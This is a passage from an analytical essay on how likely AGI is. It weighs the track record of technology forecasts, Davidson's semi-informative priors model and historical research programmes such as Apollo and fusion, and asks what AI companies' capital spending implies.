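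By a rough count from Mullins's tables, 152 (36%) of the 423 forecasts left after extreme cases were removed came true close to the predicted date, and another 84 (20%) came true earlier or later. The remaining 187 (44%) had not come true by 2018. So of the forecasts that did not come true on time, roughly three in ten were wrong about timing. Fewer than a third of all the forecasts were about technology.

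Mullins and Fye et al. both report that, for events that happened, forecasters were as likely to predict too early a date as too late a one. This comparison leaves out predicted events that had not happened. For example, a forecaster who expected something by 1990 that still did not exist in 2018 was too optimistic by at least 28 years. When the 187 forecasts of this kind are included, excessive optimism was much more common than excessive pessimism.

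Since 1970, Japan's government has regularly surveyed experts about technologies up to thirty years ahead. The surveys use the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds and sees a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The Institute for Future Engineering, a Japanese research body, followed up the topics in its *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011). Twenty years after the first survey, 28% of the topics had come true fully, 36% partly and 36% not at all. For the fifth survey, from 1991, the figures were 10%, 58% and 32%. Japan's science policy institute, NISTEP, notes that later surveys included more topics in fundamental science, which may be harder to predict, so the fall in full successes may not mean that the experts got worse.

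Around 2010, reviewers reassessed all five surveys and found that about 70% of the topics had come true at least in part. But a partly realised topic can still be far from complete. For example, if AI could do the work of accountants but not of managers, a reviewer might call AGI partly realised even though nobody had built it.

A forecast can fail even when the technology is feasible. Nuclear excavation was among Kahn and Wiener's worst-rated forecasts, yet both the United States and the Soviet Union blasted large craters with nuclear explosives in the 1960s. They gave it up because of the fallout and the politics. Other forecasts fail because a cheaper alternative appears. By contrast, nobody has achieved human hibernation even though hospitals and space agencies would have uses for it, but that does not prove it impossible.

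So the 44% in Mullins's data is an upper limit on the share of forecasts that were impossible, and the true figure is probably well below it. If specialists expect a technology within a few decades, it seems reasonable to start by assuming a better than even chance that it eventually appears. There is reason to lower that estimate for AGI, which is much more ambitious than most items on these lists, but also reason to raise it, because information technology forecasts have a stronger record. The starting estimate already accounts for expert belief, so raising it again because experts believe in AGI would count the same evidence twice.

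### Newcomb on flight and Rutherford on atomic energy

Forecasters also make the opposite mistake, calling something impossible that people later achieve. Two of the most famous examples come from Simon Newcomb, a leading American astronomer, and Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus.

Newcomb published an article on flying machines in October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew. His claim was narrower than the one he is often remembered for, that flight was impossible. He allowed that the twentieth century might well discover natural forces that would carry people between continents faster than any bird, but he doubted that anyone could do it with existing knowledge, using a machine of steel, cloth and wire driven by steam or electricity. He also wondered whether flight might be a problem that people can never solve.

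One of his arguments was that a large flying machine should be harder to keep in the air than a small one, because doubling every dimension gives the wings four times the area but makes the machine eight times as heavy. The arithmetic is correct, but engineers do not have to keep the same proportions as they build larger, and a wing produces more lift when it moves faster. The Wrights built their aircraft largely from wood, cloth and wire, and powered it with a petrol engine, which had been invented years earlier.

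*The Times* reported that Rutherford told a scientific meeting in Leicester in September 1933 that anyone who looked for power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". He was right about the process he was discussing, in which physicists fired protons at atoms. A proton that hit a nucleus could release more energy than it carried, but so few hit that the process as a whole used far more energy than it produced.

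The physicist Leo Szilard read the report and soon reasoned that if a neutron could break up a nucleus and release two more neutrons, these could break up two more nuclei, and the reaction would keep itself going. Chemists in Berlin split uranium this way in 1938, and a team in Chicago built the first reactor in 1942. Rutherford may have been less certain than he sounded, since he reportedly told a senior British official privately to keep an eye on the subject.

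Both men had good reasons to doubt a particular method, and their warnings became notorious because another method worked. Yann LeCun similarly doubts a particular method, large language models.

### Is the expert who says "impossible" usually wrong?

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke discussed both men in his 1962 book *Profiles of the Future* and drew a general rule from such cases. He wrote that a distinguished but elderly scientist who says something is possible is almost certainly right, but "when he states that something is impossible, he is very probably wrong".

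People retell these stories because the expert was wrong. Quartz introduces a list of famous failed predictions by saying that experts tend to get the direction of change right but its pace and uses wrong. That may be true, but a list of failures cannot show how often experts fail, because it leaves out the cases where they were right, which make less entertaining stories. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual-motion machines, and no one has built a working one since. Most physicists were also right to reject the 1989 claim that two chemists had produced nuclear fusion in a jar of water at room temperature.

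Suppose scientists call 200 proposals impossible and are right about 190 of them. If a popular book includes all ten mistakes and only one of the correct judgments, its readers will see experts who were wrong in ten cases out of eleven, when the true figure was one in twenty.

A fair test would need predictions that something would not happen, recorded before anyone knew the results, and the forecasting studies contain very few. The forecasts that Mullins analysed include none. Kott and Perconti include a handful, all from one author writing around 1999. He correctly predicted that ground vehicles and aircraft would not carry electromagnetic guns by 2020. He also predicted that military networks would be unable to distribute images on the battlefield, which was wrong within a few years.

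*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) comes closest to testing Clarke's rule, by comparing American predictions with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so, and predictions of no change were about as accurate as predictions of change. Specialists in a field did no better than other people. These results suggest that people who expected no change were wrong fairly often, though hardly often enough to fit the rule's "very probably". They don't quite test the rule, because many of these people may have thought a new technology was possible but unlikely to catch on.

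The reasons behind a claim that a technology is impossible are a better guide to its truth than the age or fame of the person who makes it. A perpetual-motion machine would violate the conservation of energy, which has survived every test, so a cleverer design would not help. Newcomb and Rutherford had no such law to cite and only knew of no method that would work. Someone can find a method quickly, as Szilard did when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. People who deny that AGI is possible have not found such a law either, so their denials deserve more weight as doubts about known methods than as evidence that no method exists.

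The other half of Clarke's rule matters more for AGI, because very few AI researchers say that AGI is impossible. That half also lacks data, and it is much harder to refute. Robert Boyle, one of the founders of chemistry, believed that people could turn base metals into gold, and in 1689 he helped persuade the English Parliament to repeal an old law against trying. No chemical method could have worked, but in 1980 physicists used a particle accelerator to turn a tiny amount of bismuth into gold, at a cost far greater than the gold's value. Boyle was therefore right that it was possible, although he was wrong about the method and it took nearly three hundred more years.

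## How often do large research efforts reach their goal?

Many of the forecasts in those collections were about things that no research field had set out to build. AGI has had a field pursuing it, with varying conviction, since 1956, and that effort ought to be some evidence that AGI is achievable. Tom Davidson tried to estimate how much in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956 and has since been told each year only how much effort went into AI and that AGI had not arrived. He then asked what probability this person should give to AGI being developed by a certain date.

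### From failed years to a probability

The simplest answer comes from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Suppose you know only that the sun has risen on each of the past N days. Laplace assumed that the sun has a fixed chance of rising each day, and that at the outset every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely. The probability of a sunrise tomorrow is then (N + 1) ÷ (N + 2). You get the same answer if you add two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without, and take the share of days with a sunrise.

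For AGI, each year of research takes the place of a day, and every year so far has been a failure, which made 64 failures by the end of 2020. Adding the two imaginary years, one of them a success, gives one success in 66 years, so the chance of AGI in 2021 was 1/66. If 2021 also failed, the chance for 2022 was 1/67, and so on. Over the sixteen years to the end of 2036, these yearly chances combine to 20%.

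Davidson rejects this figure because the same rule implies that in 1956, before any failures, the chance of AGI was 1/2 in the first year and 91% within ten years. Ambitious projects rarely succeed in their first year, and a sensible starting point should reflect that. The rule's results also depend on an arbitrary choice of unit, since counting in months instead of years raises the chance for the first decade from 91% to 99%.

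He therefore replaces Laplace's assumptions with four inputs that people can choose. The most important is the first-trial probability, which is the chance of success in the first year (or other unit) of effort, judged before anyone has seen a failure.

Another input is the number of virtual successes, which are imaginary successes like the one in Laplace's rule. The more there are, the less each failure lowers the first estimate. If the first estimate is 1/100 per year and 50 years of failure follow, the estimate for the next year falls to 1/150 with one virtual success, 1/105 with ten, and 1/600 with a tenth of one. Davidson finds one virtual success the most reasonable. The remaining inputs are the date from which failures count, for which he mostly uses 1956, and the definition of a trial, which can be a year or a certain increase in research or computing power.

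With one virtual success the arithmetic is short. Write the first-trial probability as 1/X. After k failed years, the chance that the next year succeeds is 1/(X + k), so the chance that it fails is (X + k − 1)/(X + k). If n years have already failed, the chance that the next m years all fail is a product of m such fractions:

(X + n − 1)/(X + n) × (X + n)/(X + n + 1) × … × (X + n + m − 2)/(X + n + m − 1)

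Each denominator cancels the numerator after it, which leaves (X + n − 1)/(X + n + m − 1). Subtracting this from 1 gives:

chance of success = m ÷ (X − 1 + n + m)

Laplace's rule is the case where X is 2, and 16 ÷ (1 + 64 + 16) is the 20% found above. Davidson's central choice for X is 300, which gives 16 ÷ (299 + 64 + 16), or about 4% by 2036. (Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a helpful guide to the model, gives the first-trial probability itself as 4%. This is a slip, because 4% is the result and the input is 1/300. A first-trial probability of 4% would give about 15% by 2036.)

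The formula assumes that AGI is possible. Davidson also allows for some initial probability that it is impossible, which rises as failures accumulate. The table shows how both results depend on the first-trial probability, starting from a 10% probability that AGI is impossible.

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, if possible | AGI by 2100, if possible | Belief that AGI is impossible, after 64 failed years |
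|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 55% | 88% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 41% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 9% | 33% | 15% |
| 1/300 | 4% | 18% | 12% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 7% | 11% |

Sixty-four years of failure is strong evidence against AGI only for people who expected early success, as Herbert Simon did. Someone who began in 1956 with a 1/300 chance of success in the first year, assuming AGI was possible, gave an 82% chance to 64 failures in a row (299 ÷ 363). If AGI was impossible, the failures were certain. The likelihood ratio in favour of impossibility is therefore only 100 ÷ 82, or about 1.2, which raises a 10% belief that AGI is impossible to about 12%. Someone who started with the same 10% belief but used Laplace's rule would have been 88% sure by 2020 that AGI was impossible.

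So if someone thinks AGI is very unlikely in the near future, the long record of failure can't be their main reason. They must have thought from the beginning that AGI would take many centuries, or have some other evidence about how far away it is.

Starting the count of failures earlier lowers the chance of AGI only modestly if years with less progress count for less. A sceptic could start in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have wanted to automate their work since ancient times. Counting every year equally would reduce the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2%, but it would treat a Bronze Age year as being as much of an attempt at AGI as a modern one. When Davidson weights each year by its technological or economic progress, the seven thousand years before 1956 count as only 140 to 220 modern ones, and the chance falls from 4% to about 3%.

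### Where the first-trial probability comes from

The estimate then depends on whether 1/300 is a sensible first-trial probability. With one virtual success, that figure means that someone in 1956 should have been very uncertain about when AGI would arrive, giving it a 50% chance of arriving within 299 years and a 25% chance within the first century.

Davidson arrives at the figure by comparing AGI with four reference classes. He gives the most weight to an "ambitious but feasible technology that a serious STEM field is explicitly trying to build". He lists eleven such achievements, which took a median of 75 years. Open Philanthropy's summary of his report describes several. Before 1900 nobody had made a sustained, controlled flight in a heavier-than-air machine, and by 1969 people had landed on the Moon. In 1927 biologists didn't know that DNA carries genetic information, and by 1957 they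 understood how it relates to RNA and proteins.

Davidson knows that such a list favours success, because he chose the examples from fields that had succeeded. Taking the 75 years at face value would have given him about 1/75. He instead offers 1/50 as an optimistic estimate for the class and 1/300 as a conservative one.

The other three classes mostly limit how high the figure can go. One is technology that transforms work and society. Davidson counts two cases, the invention of farming and the Industrial Revolution, and infers an upper limit of about 1/130. Another is all the other ambitious technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020. If each had a high yearly chance of success, the world should see far more breakthroughs per decade than it does, which suggests a limit of 1/100 or lower. The last class is notable conjectures in mathematics, of which mathematicians resolved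 about one in 170 per year. Only this class of the four has good data, but he thinks it is the least relevant because proving a conjecture is not much like building AGI.

Davidson calls all these arguments "fairly weak" and says that a reasonable person could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more. He had no data on how often ambitious research fields achieve their central aims, and he lists collecting it as future work. The model's formula therefore specifies how failures should change an estimate, but it gives little guidance on what the estimate should be and can't correct for a poor choice of X.

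Davidson's model is also hard to use as a check on expert opinion, because it partly depends on that opinion. AGI belongs in his main reference class only if it is feasible, and his evidence for this is largely that experts say so. He cites an early round of AI Impacts' survey, and the summary refers to an "expert consensus" that AGI will eventually be possible. He leaves out the dates that experts give, but his starting figure already relies on their belief that AGI can be built at all. The same belief helps to justify his low starting weight on impossibility, as does the human brain, which shows that general intelligence is physically possible.

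Multiplying Davidson's odds by a likelihood ratio for expert belief would therefore count that belief twice. To measure what expert belief adds, we would need to compare how often research fields succeed when most experts consider the goal feasible with how often they succeed when most experts don't. If the reference class were not limited to feasible goals, it would also have to include the searches for the elixir of life and perpetual motion machines, and 1/300 might be too high.

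### Counting researchers instead of years

A year of AI research in 2020 involved far more people than one in 1960. Davidson therefore redefines a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever devoted to AI. He uses percentages because research tends to become harder as a field grows, so ten more researchers matter much more to a field of twenty than to a field of ten thousand. If the total grows by a steady percentage each year, the number of trials per year stays constant, and faster growth produces more trials.

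He takes the typical growth rate to be 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. At that rate, the new definition gives the same probabilities as counting calendar years. But the number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year for two decades, so each year of AI research counts as about 2.6 ordinary years (11 ÷ 4.3). The 64 failed years then count as about 164, and the 16 years to 2036 count as about 41. The chance of AGI by 2036 becomes 41 ÷ (299 + 164 + 41), or about 8%, twice the earlier figure.

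The chance doubles instead of rising 2.6 times because faster growth also means more failed attempts, and 164 failures are stronger evidence that a goal is difficult than 64 are.

Davidson does a similar calculation with computing power, in which a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount anyone has used to develop a single AI system. This gives a 15% chance by 2036. The calculation needs a forecast of spending, and he considers two scenarios, in which the largest training run by 2036 costs $100 million or $100 billion. It also needs an assumption about how much computing power is worth compared with research, or about how much computing power the human brain uses, so it is the most speculative of the three.

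Davidson's overall estimate combines all three definitions and starts with a 10% probability that AGI is impossible. As of 2021, it gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and a 20% chance by 2100 (range 5% to 35%). The median expert in the LEAP survey gave an 80% chance of AGI this century. The survey and Davidson's model use different definitions of AGI, but moving from 20% to 80% means moving from odds of 1:4 to 4:1, so the experts would need evidence that his model leaves out, with a combined likelihood ratio of 16.

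### Do years of research resemble trials?

The model treats each year of research as a trial with the same chance of success. In the discussion under *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* on the web forum LessWrong, one reader dismissed this as worthless. The reader argued that the earliest attempts at any particular invention have practically no chance, because the necessary knowledge and materials do not exist, and that once they do, success soon becomes almost inevitable. Thousands of inventors in ancient Greece could have worked for centuries without producing an electric light bulb. On this view, it makes no sense to speak of the probability of a "first trial", let alone to infer anything from it about the hundredth.

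Another reader replied with the example of Thomas Edison, who tried thousands of materials for the filament of his bulb, each with about the same chance of working. If he had tried carbonised cotton earlier, he would have finished earlier. The critic answered that Edison's search was only the last part of a much longer one. Humphry Davy had made a wire glow with electricity at the beginning of the nineteenth century, and an inventor had patented an incandescent bulb about forty years before Edison's. Both readers seem to be right about the part they describe. The lottery comparison fits a search among known candidates fairly well, but it fits poorly the decades in which people work out where to search.

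Davidson accepts that the chance of success isn't constant, but replies that assuming it is constant has little effect on the results. He built alternative models in which researchers must complete several separate tasks, or several steps in order, before they have AGI. In these models the chance of success is very low at first, rises for some decades and then slowly falls, which is much closer to what the critic described. He chose the inputs so that each model gave the same chance of AGI within the first hundred years as the simple one. After a few decades, the yearly chances in the simple and complex models differed by less than a factor of two. The simple model gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036, a model with two tasks gives 5.4%, and one with a hundred tasks gives 6.9%.

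The results agree because none of the models includes information about how many steps remain. Someone who knows nothing about the progress made in 64 years of research must allow that only one step might be left. If she learns that several are left, the results no longer agree. Davidson's example uses Laplace's generous rule, which gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. If two independent parts of AGI were still unsolved after 64 years of work on each, the chance of solving both by 2036 would be 20% of 20%, or 4%. With three parts, it would be 0.8%, though the chance of solving all three by 2120 would still be 22%.

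Davidson's defence works for the question he set himself, which was what to believe without knowing anything about the state of AI. It is much weaker as a defence of using his 8% as an actual forecast. A single figure also doesn't show how little evidence lies behind it. An estimate of 8% can come from seeing something happen eight times in a hundred or from averaging several guesses. Davidson's came from averaging guesses, so his ranges are more informative than his central estimates.

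### What has happened since 2021

Davidson deliberately left out what AI systems could do, how fast they were improving, estimates of the computing power that AGI would need, and any physical or mathematical limits. He thought this made his near-term figures too high, because AI systems in 2020 were obviously far from AGI. Ruling out AGI before the end of 2025 on those grounds would lower his estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%.

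The omission now has the opposite effect. Unless AGI has already arrived, as Jensen Huang and a few others hold, the years from 2021 to 2026 count as six more failures in the simple model. With 70 failed years and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2100 falls from 18% to 74 ÷ (299 + 70 + 74), or just under 17%. Someone who relied only on this calculation would have become slightly more doubtful about AGI during the six years in which AI systems went from writing passable paragraphs to helping prove the Riemann hypothesis. The model is still useful for weighing the failures before 2021 and for countering the view that they settle the question.

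### Programmes that got there

Davidson's main reference class is not based on data, so this table lists some actual programmes. Its costs are not adjusted for inflation.

| Programme | Main years | Approximate cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project (fission bomb) | 1942–1945 | $2 billion | First test in July 1945 |
| Apollo (Moon landing) | 1961–1972 | $25 billion | First landing in July 1969 |
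| Human Genome Project | 1990–2003 | $2.7 billion | About 92% of the sequence |
| Fusion power | Since the early 1950s | Tens of billions of dollars, in many countries | No power plant yet |
| American nuclear-powered aircraft | 1946–1961 | $1 billion | Cancelled |
| Japan's Fifth Generation computers | 1982–1992 | $400 million | Machines built, wider aims not met |

The effort to build an atom bomb began only after chemists in Berlin split uranium at the end of 1938, when much of the hardest science was already done. Open Philanthropy's summary presents the bomb as an achievement of fifteen years, from 1930 to 1945, but in 1930 physicists did not yet know of the strong nuclear force and nobody was trying to build a bomb. Within months of the Berlin discovery, physicists had good reason to think that a chain reaction was possible. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Birmingham,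 calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of the rare isotope uranium-235. Their figure was much too low, but from it the British government learned that a bomb might be light enough for an aircraft to carry.

The Manhattan Project still had to produce the fissile material and assemble it fast enough. Its managers did not know which way of separating uranium would work, so they built plants for several at once, and made plutonium as well. In 1944 their scientists found that the simplest bomb design would fail with plutonium, and they reorganised the laboratory at Los Alamos around a much harder one. A programme with a single method and less money might have failed at that point. Germany's physicists also started from the discovery of fission, but they had not built a working reactor when the war ended.

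President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit to a Moon landing in May 1961, twenty days after the first American human spaceflight, which lasted fifteen minutes. But the physics of the journey was more than two centuries old, engineers could calculate how much thrust and fuel a rocket would need, and satellites had already orbited the Earth. Engineers did not yet know how to join two spacecraft in orbit, which was first done in 1966, or whether a crew could work in space for a week or more. They tested both before the landing. The Soviet Union had the same goal and a longer record in space, but it started late and spent less. Its Moon rocket, the N1, failed in all four test flights, and the government gave up the attempt in the 1970s.

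In 1990 biologists set out to read the three billion letters of the human genome in fifteen years for $3 billion. They had known how to read DNA since the 1970s, but the longest genome anyone had finished was that of a virus, with about 230,000 letters. The plan relied on the method continuing to get much faster and cheaper, and it did, helped in the last years by competition from a private company, Celera. The project announced that it had finished in 2003, two years early. By a strict standard it could have been judged a failure, because about 8% of the genome was still missing. Most of the missing parts were long repetitive stretches that the machines of the day could not put in order, and other researchers completed the genome only in 2022.

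### Programmes that did not

Controlled fusion is the best-known research effort that experts have always thought feasible but have never finished. Fusion powers the Sun, and the United States used it in a bomb in 1952. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, opening a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would control it within two decades. By 1957 physicists had a theory of how hot and dense the fuel had to be. But they did not understand well how such hot gas behaves in a magnetic field, and it repeatedly escaped in ways they had not expected.

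A lack of money also slowed fusion research. In 1980 Congress passed a law that aimed for a demonstration plant by about 2000, but later budgets fell far short of what the plan required. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules out of a fusion reaction after its lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to the fuel, though the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. Private companies had raised nearly $10 billion by 2025, and the one with the most ambitious schedule promises electricity for customers in 2028. ITER, the large international reactor under construction in France, will not use its full fuel mixture until 2039 under its managers' current plan, and it will never generate electricity. Fusion research has not reached its goal after seventy years, but it's too early to say that it has failed.

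The American air force wanted a nuclear-powered bomber that could stay in the air for days. Reactors and jet engines already existed, and by 1956 engineers had run a jet engine on a reactor's heat on the ground. A bomber also carried a working reactor on 47 flights, although the reactor did not power it. The weight of the shielding needed to protect the crew was a serious problem from the start, and nobody had a good answer to what would happen in a crash. Meanwhile, long-range missiles and refuelling in the air had removed most of the need for such a plane. Kennedy cancelled the programme in March 1961, two months before he proposed landing a man on the Moon. The engineers could quite possibly have made a nuclear aircraft fly if funding had continued.

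Japan's Fifth Generation project is the closest of these cases to AGI. In 1982 the country's trade ministry brought together researchers from Japan's largest electronics companies to build computers that would reason with logic, draw on large stores of knowledge, and eventually converse and translate. Small programs that reasoned in this way already worked, and some were saving companies money. No theory implied that the approach would extend to ordinary language or common sense, and it didn't. The researchers did build parallel computers that ran logical programs quickly, but cheaper general-purpose machines soon caught up with them. People now converse with computers and use them to translate, so experts in 1982 who thought the project's wider aims feasible were right, although they expected a different method to achieve them.

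People spent centuries on perpetual motion and alchemy, though neither was ever a programme with a budget. Inventors had been drawing wheels meant to turn themselves since at least the Middle Ages. Repeated failure was the main evidence against such machines until physicists established the conservation of energy in the 1840s. In the 1870s, John Keely of Philadelphia began raising money from investors for a motor that supposedly drew a new force from water. The physics was clear by then, and after his death investigators found what looked like equipment for compressed air under his laboratory.

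Alchemists believed that metals were mixtures whose proportions a skilled person could change. Their plan would have been reasonable if that had been true. In the late eighteenth century, chemists concluded that gold and lead are elements, which made transmutation look hopeless. But the nucleus of one element can change into that of another, and physicists used this to make gold from bismuth in 1980. In 2025, scientists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, reported that collisions between lead nuclei had produced about 29 trillionths of a gram of gold over four years. Alchemists had no means of doing this and no idea that such means could exist, so their centuries of failure with furnaces and acids were almost no evidence about whether transmutation was possible.

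Davidson says his model would not give alchemy the same probability as AGI, because the count of failures would begin much earlier, the initial probability that it is impossible would be higher, and few people now work on it. These adjustments are sensible, but someone who made them in 1850 would have given transmutation almost no chance, even though it was possible.

### What people could have known in advance

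Before each of the three successful efforts began, people already understood the process they planned to use and could calculate or measure how far they had to go. Physicists could estimate how much uranium a bomb needed, engineers could work out the size of a Moon rocket, and biologists could divide three billion letters by the number a laboratory read in a day. The alchemists and the designers of the Fifth Generation could not make such estimates. But this knowledge was not enough by itself, since the designers of nuclear aircraft also understood their physics, and fusion researchers knew what temperature and density they had to reach.

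A more useful difference may be what counted as success. The bomb, the landing and the genome projects had to succeed only once or a few times, and their sponsors hardly cared about the price. A fusion plant has to compete with gas and solar power, and a nuclear bomber had to be better than a missile. Goals like these can fail even when the engineering is possible, because something else does the same job more cheaply. AGI is more like fusion power under Davidson's definition, which requires it to cost no more than a human worker. It is more like the Moon landing if the proposition is only that people can build AI that does nearly all intellectual work at human level, with no limit on cost.

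In other respects, AGI research shares features with both groups. Researchers can measure steady improvement in AI systems, as the genome project's planners could with their sequencing machines, and they have large and patient sponsors. But they have no theory of how much computing power or data AGI requires, and cannot calculate how far away it is. The designers of the Fifth Generation project were in the same position, and they too had small systems that worked.

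A research programme can fail even when its goal is feasible. Germany failed to build an atomic bomb and the Soviet Union failed to land anyone on the Moon, but the United States did both. The share of programmes that succeed is therefore lower than the share of goals that people eventually achieve. If three independent programmes each have a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Many companies and governments are working on advanced AI, but most use similar methods, so if one fails because of its method, the others probably will too.

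These eight cases should not be treated as a base rate. Three of the eight succeeded, but replacing perpetual motion and alchemy with the polio vaccine and satellite navigation would raise the success rate from 37.5% to 62.5%. Memorable programmes, like famous predictions, are not a representative sample, and it is easy to find features that seem to separate the successes from the failures once the outcomes are known. A real base rate would need a list of the central aims that research fields had declared by some past date, compiled without regard to how they turned out. Davidson suggested a version of this in 2021, starting from what people in 1920 thought would be the great developments of the century.

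## What do the money and the number of researchers show?

Technology companies now spend more on data centres in a year than governments spent on the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme and the Human Genome Project combined, after adjusting for inflation. Each of those programmes had a single goal, so its budget showed how much its backers wanted to achieve that goal. Data centres can serve many purposes, most of which don't require AGI.

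### How much money and how many people

In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital projects, mainly data centres and the chips inside them. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that this was 84% more than in the same quarter of 2025, and gives the companies' forecasts for the whole year. The table compares those forecasts with earlier spending figures from *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026).

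| Capital spending ($ billion) | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast in October) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 83 | 132 | 220 |
| Google (Alphabet) | 31 | 53 | 91 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 44 | 65 | 170 |
| Meta | 31 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 |
| Total | 150 | 219 | 360 | 720–740 |

Microsoft's figures up to 2025 cover financial years ending in June, so its increase is not exactly comparable with the others. Wachter and Wachter expect the 2026 total, including Oracle, to equal about 2.4% of American GDP. Investment in the telecoms boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5% of GDP. A forecast in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, which also covers four Chinese companies, puts the 2026 total at $957 billion.

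All of these figures include spending on things other than trying to build AGI. The four companies were already spending $150 billion in 2022, much of it on warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing. Most of the increase since then is for AI, but companies can use the same chips to train new models, answer customers' questions or choose which advertisements to show, and they do not publish the split. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, about $5 billion of it on research and training and the rest on running models for users. Even the $5 billion was not spent purely in pursuit of AGI, since better models also attract more customers.

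The number of researchers is less certain than the amount of money. AI Impacts' 2023 survey went to about 18,000 recent authors. O'Donovan and colleagues' broader survey got more than 4,000 replies at a 4% response rate, so it must have gone to about 100,000 people. Both counts leave out company researchers who do not publish.

Very few of these people work directly on AGI. A 2020 survey by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, found 72 projects in 37 countries that were trying to build AGI. Most were small or medium-sized. The largest companies have since adopted the same goal, so anyone repeating the count would have to decide whether, for example, an engineer who makes a chatbot faster is working on AGI.

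### What a rational bet implies

Sarma and colleagues reasonably call this spending an informed bet. The people who approve it can see unreleased systems and hire the best advisers, and many of them will lose a great deal if they are wrong. Earlier waves of enthusiasm for AI never attracted comparable sums. Cyc, the most ambitious project of the 1980s boom, was a hand-written store of common-sense knowledge. It received about $500 million over a decade, and the four companies now spend that much in about six hours.

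Wachter and Wachter try to calculate what the companies must believe, assuming that each one invests until the last dollar just breaks even. On that assumption, the investment they project through 2027 makes sense only if productivity in the AI sector rises to about 2.7 times its previous level. That is very optimistic, but the companies could achieve it by selling excellent software tools, without ever building AGI. The calculation also assumes that the companies are investing rationally, which critics of the boom dispute.

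Even a rational investor may need only a small chance of AGI. Suppose that an outlay C has a probability p of winning a prize worth V. The bet is worth making if pV is greater than C, or in other words if:

p > C ÷ V

If the outlay is $1 trillion and the prize is worth $20 trillion, a 5% chance is enough. Now suppose that ordinary products will return R whether or not AGI arrives. Only the rest of the outlay is at risk, so the condition becomes:

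p > (C − R) ÷ V

If ordinary products return $0.8 trillion, then $0.2 trillion is at risk and the investor needs only a 1% chance of AGI. If those products return the full $1 trillion, the investment makes sense even for someone certain that AGI is impossible.

These figures are invented, and realistic changes can raise the threshold. If the prize is ten years away and investors require a return of 10% a year, $20 trillion is worth about $7.7 trillion today. The threshold then rises from 5% to 13% without the income from ordinary products, and from 1% to 2.6% with it. An investor who also thinks a rival has a three-in-four chance of taking the prize must multiply these thresholds by four. But the threshold is only a minimum. An investor who gives AGI a 15% chance might spend as much as one who gives it a 95% chance, so we can't tell from the amount which estimate an investor holds.

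The threshold also applies to the chance that AGI arrives soon enough to repay the investor. Someone who puts that chance at 5% may put the chance of AGI by 2100 at 90%, so investment implies only a low minimum for how likely investors think AGI is this century.

Investment in a company with nothing else to sell is a clearer test of whether investors believe advanced AI is achievable. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and said it would do nothing else until it had released its first product, a safe superintelligence. By April 2025 investors had put in about $3 billion, and the company was valued at $32 billion. They could not have been counting on revenue from chatbots. But if success would make the company worth $2 trillion, a 1.6% chance of success is enough to justify that valuation, and an investor can also profit by selling the shares to someone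 more optimistic.

If AGI were impossible but research had not yet revealed the obstacle, investors would probably spend nearly as much as they do now, because they would still have profitable products and would perhaps see a few per cent chance of achieving AGI. The likelihood ratio is therefore probably closer to 1 than to the 3 that someone who accepts the argument might choose.

### Other reasons to spend

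A company may invest mainly to protect what it already has. *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth* (Love and Soper, 2026) reports that AI products are taking business from some of the older products that pay for them. For a company whose existing business is worth $3 trillion, spending $200 billion on AI is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing that business by seven percentage points. This requires only that chatbots might replace search engines. Rivals reason the same way, and each one's spending gives the others more to fear. In *AI race sends Big Tech's capital spending to stratospheric high* (Day and Bang, 2026), the analyst Gil Luria says the companies see a market in which the winner takes most, and that "none of them is willing to lose".

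The companies that spend the most on AI are likely to have overestimated what it will be worth. Three oil engineers described this effect, now called the winner's curse, in 1971 to explain why companies that won auctions for drilling rights often earned poor returns. Suppose that ten companies estimate the value of an oilfield worth $100 million, and that their errors average zero with a standard deviation of $30 million. The highest estimate will on average be about $146 million, and the company that made it will probably win the auction. The same selection applies to AI companies, even though they are not bidding for a single field. Apple, which could have afforded to compete, spent only about $13 billion on capital projects of all kinds in its 2025 financial year. Total spending on AI reflects the judgment of the optimists but not that of investors who looked at the same evidence and stayed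 away.

Investors may also copy each other. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how copying can lead even rational people to make the same mistake. Suppose investors decide one after another whether to back a technology that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has done private research that is right 60% of the time, and can see what earlier investors did but not what their research found. The first investor follows her own research. The second follows his if it agrees with her choice, and otherwise tosses a coin.

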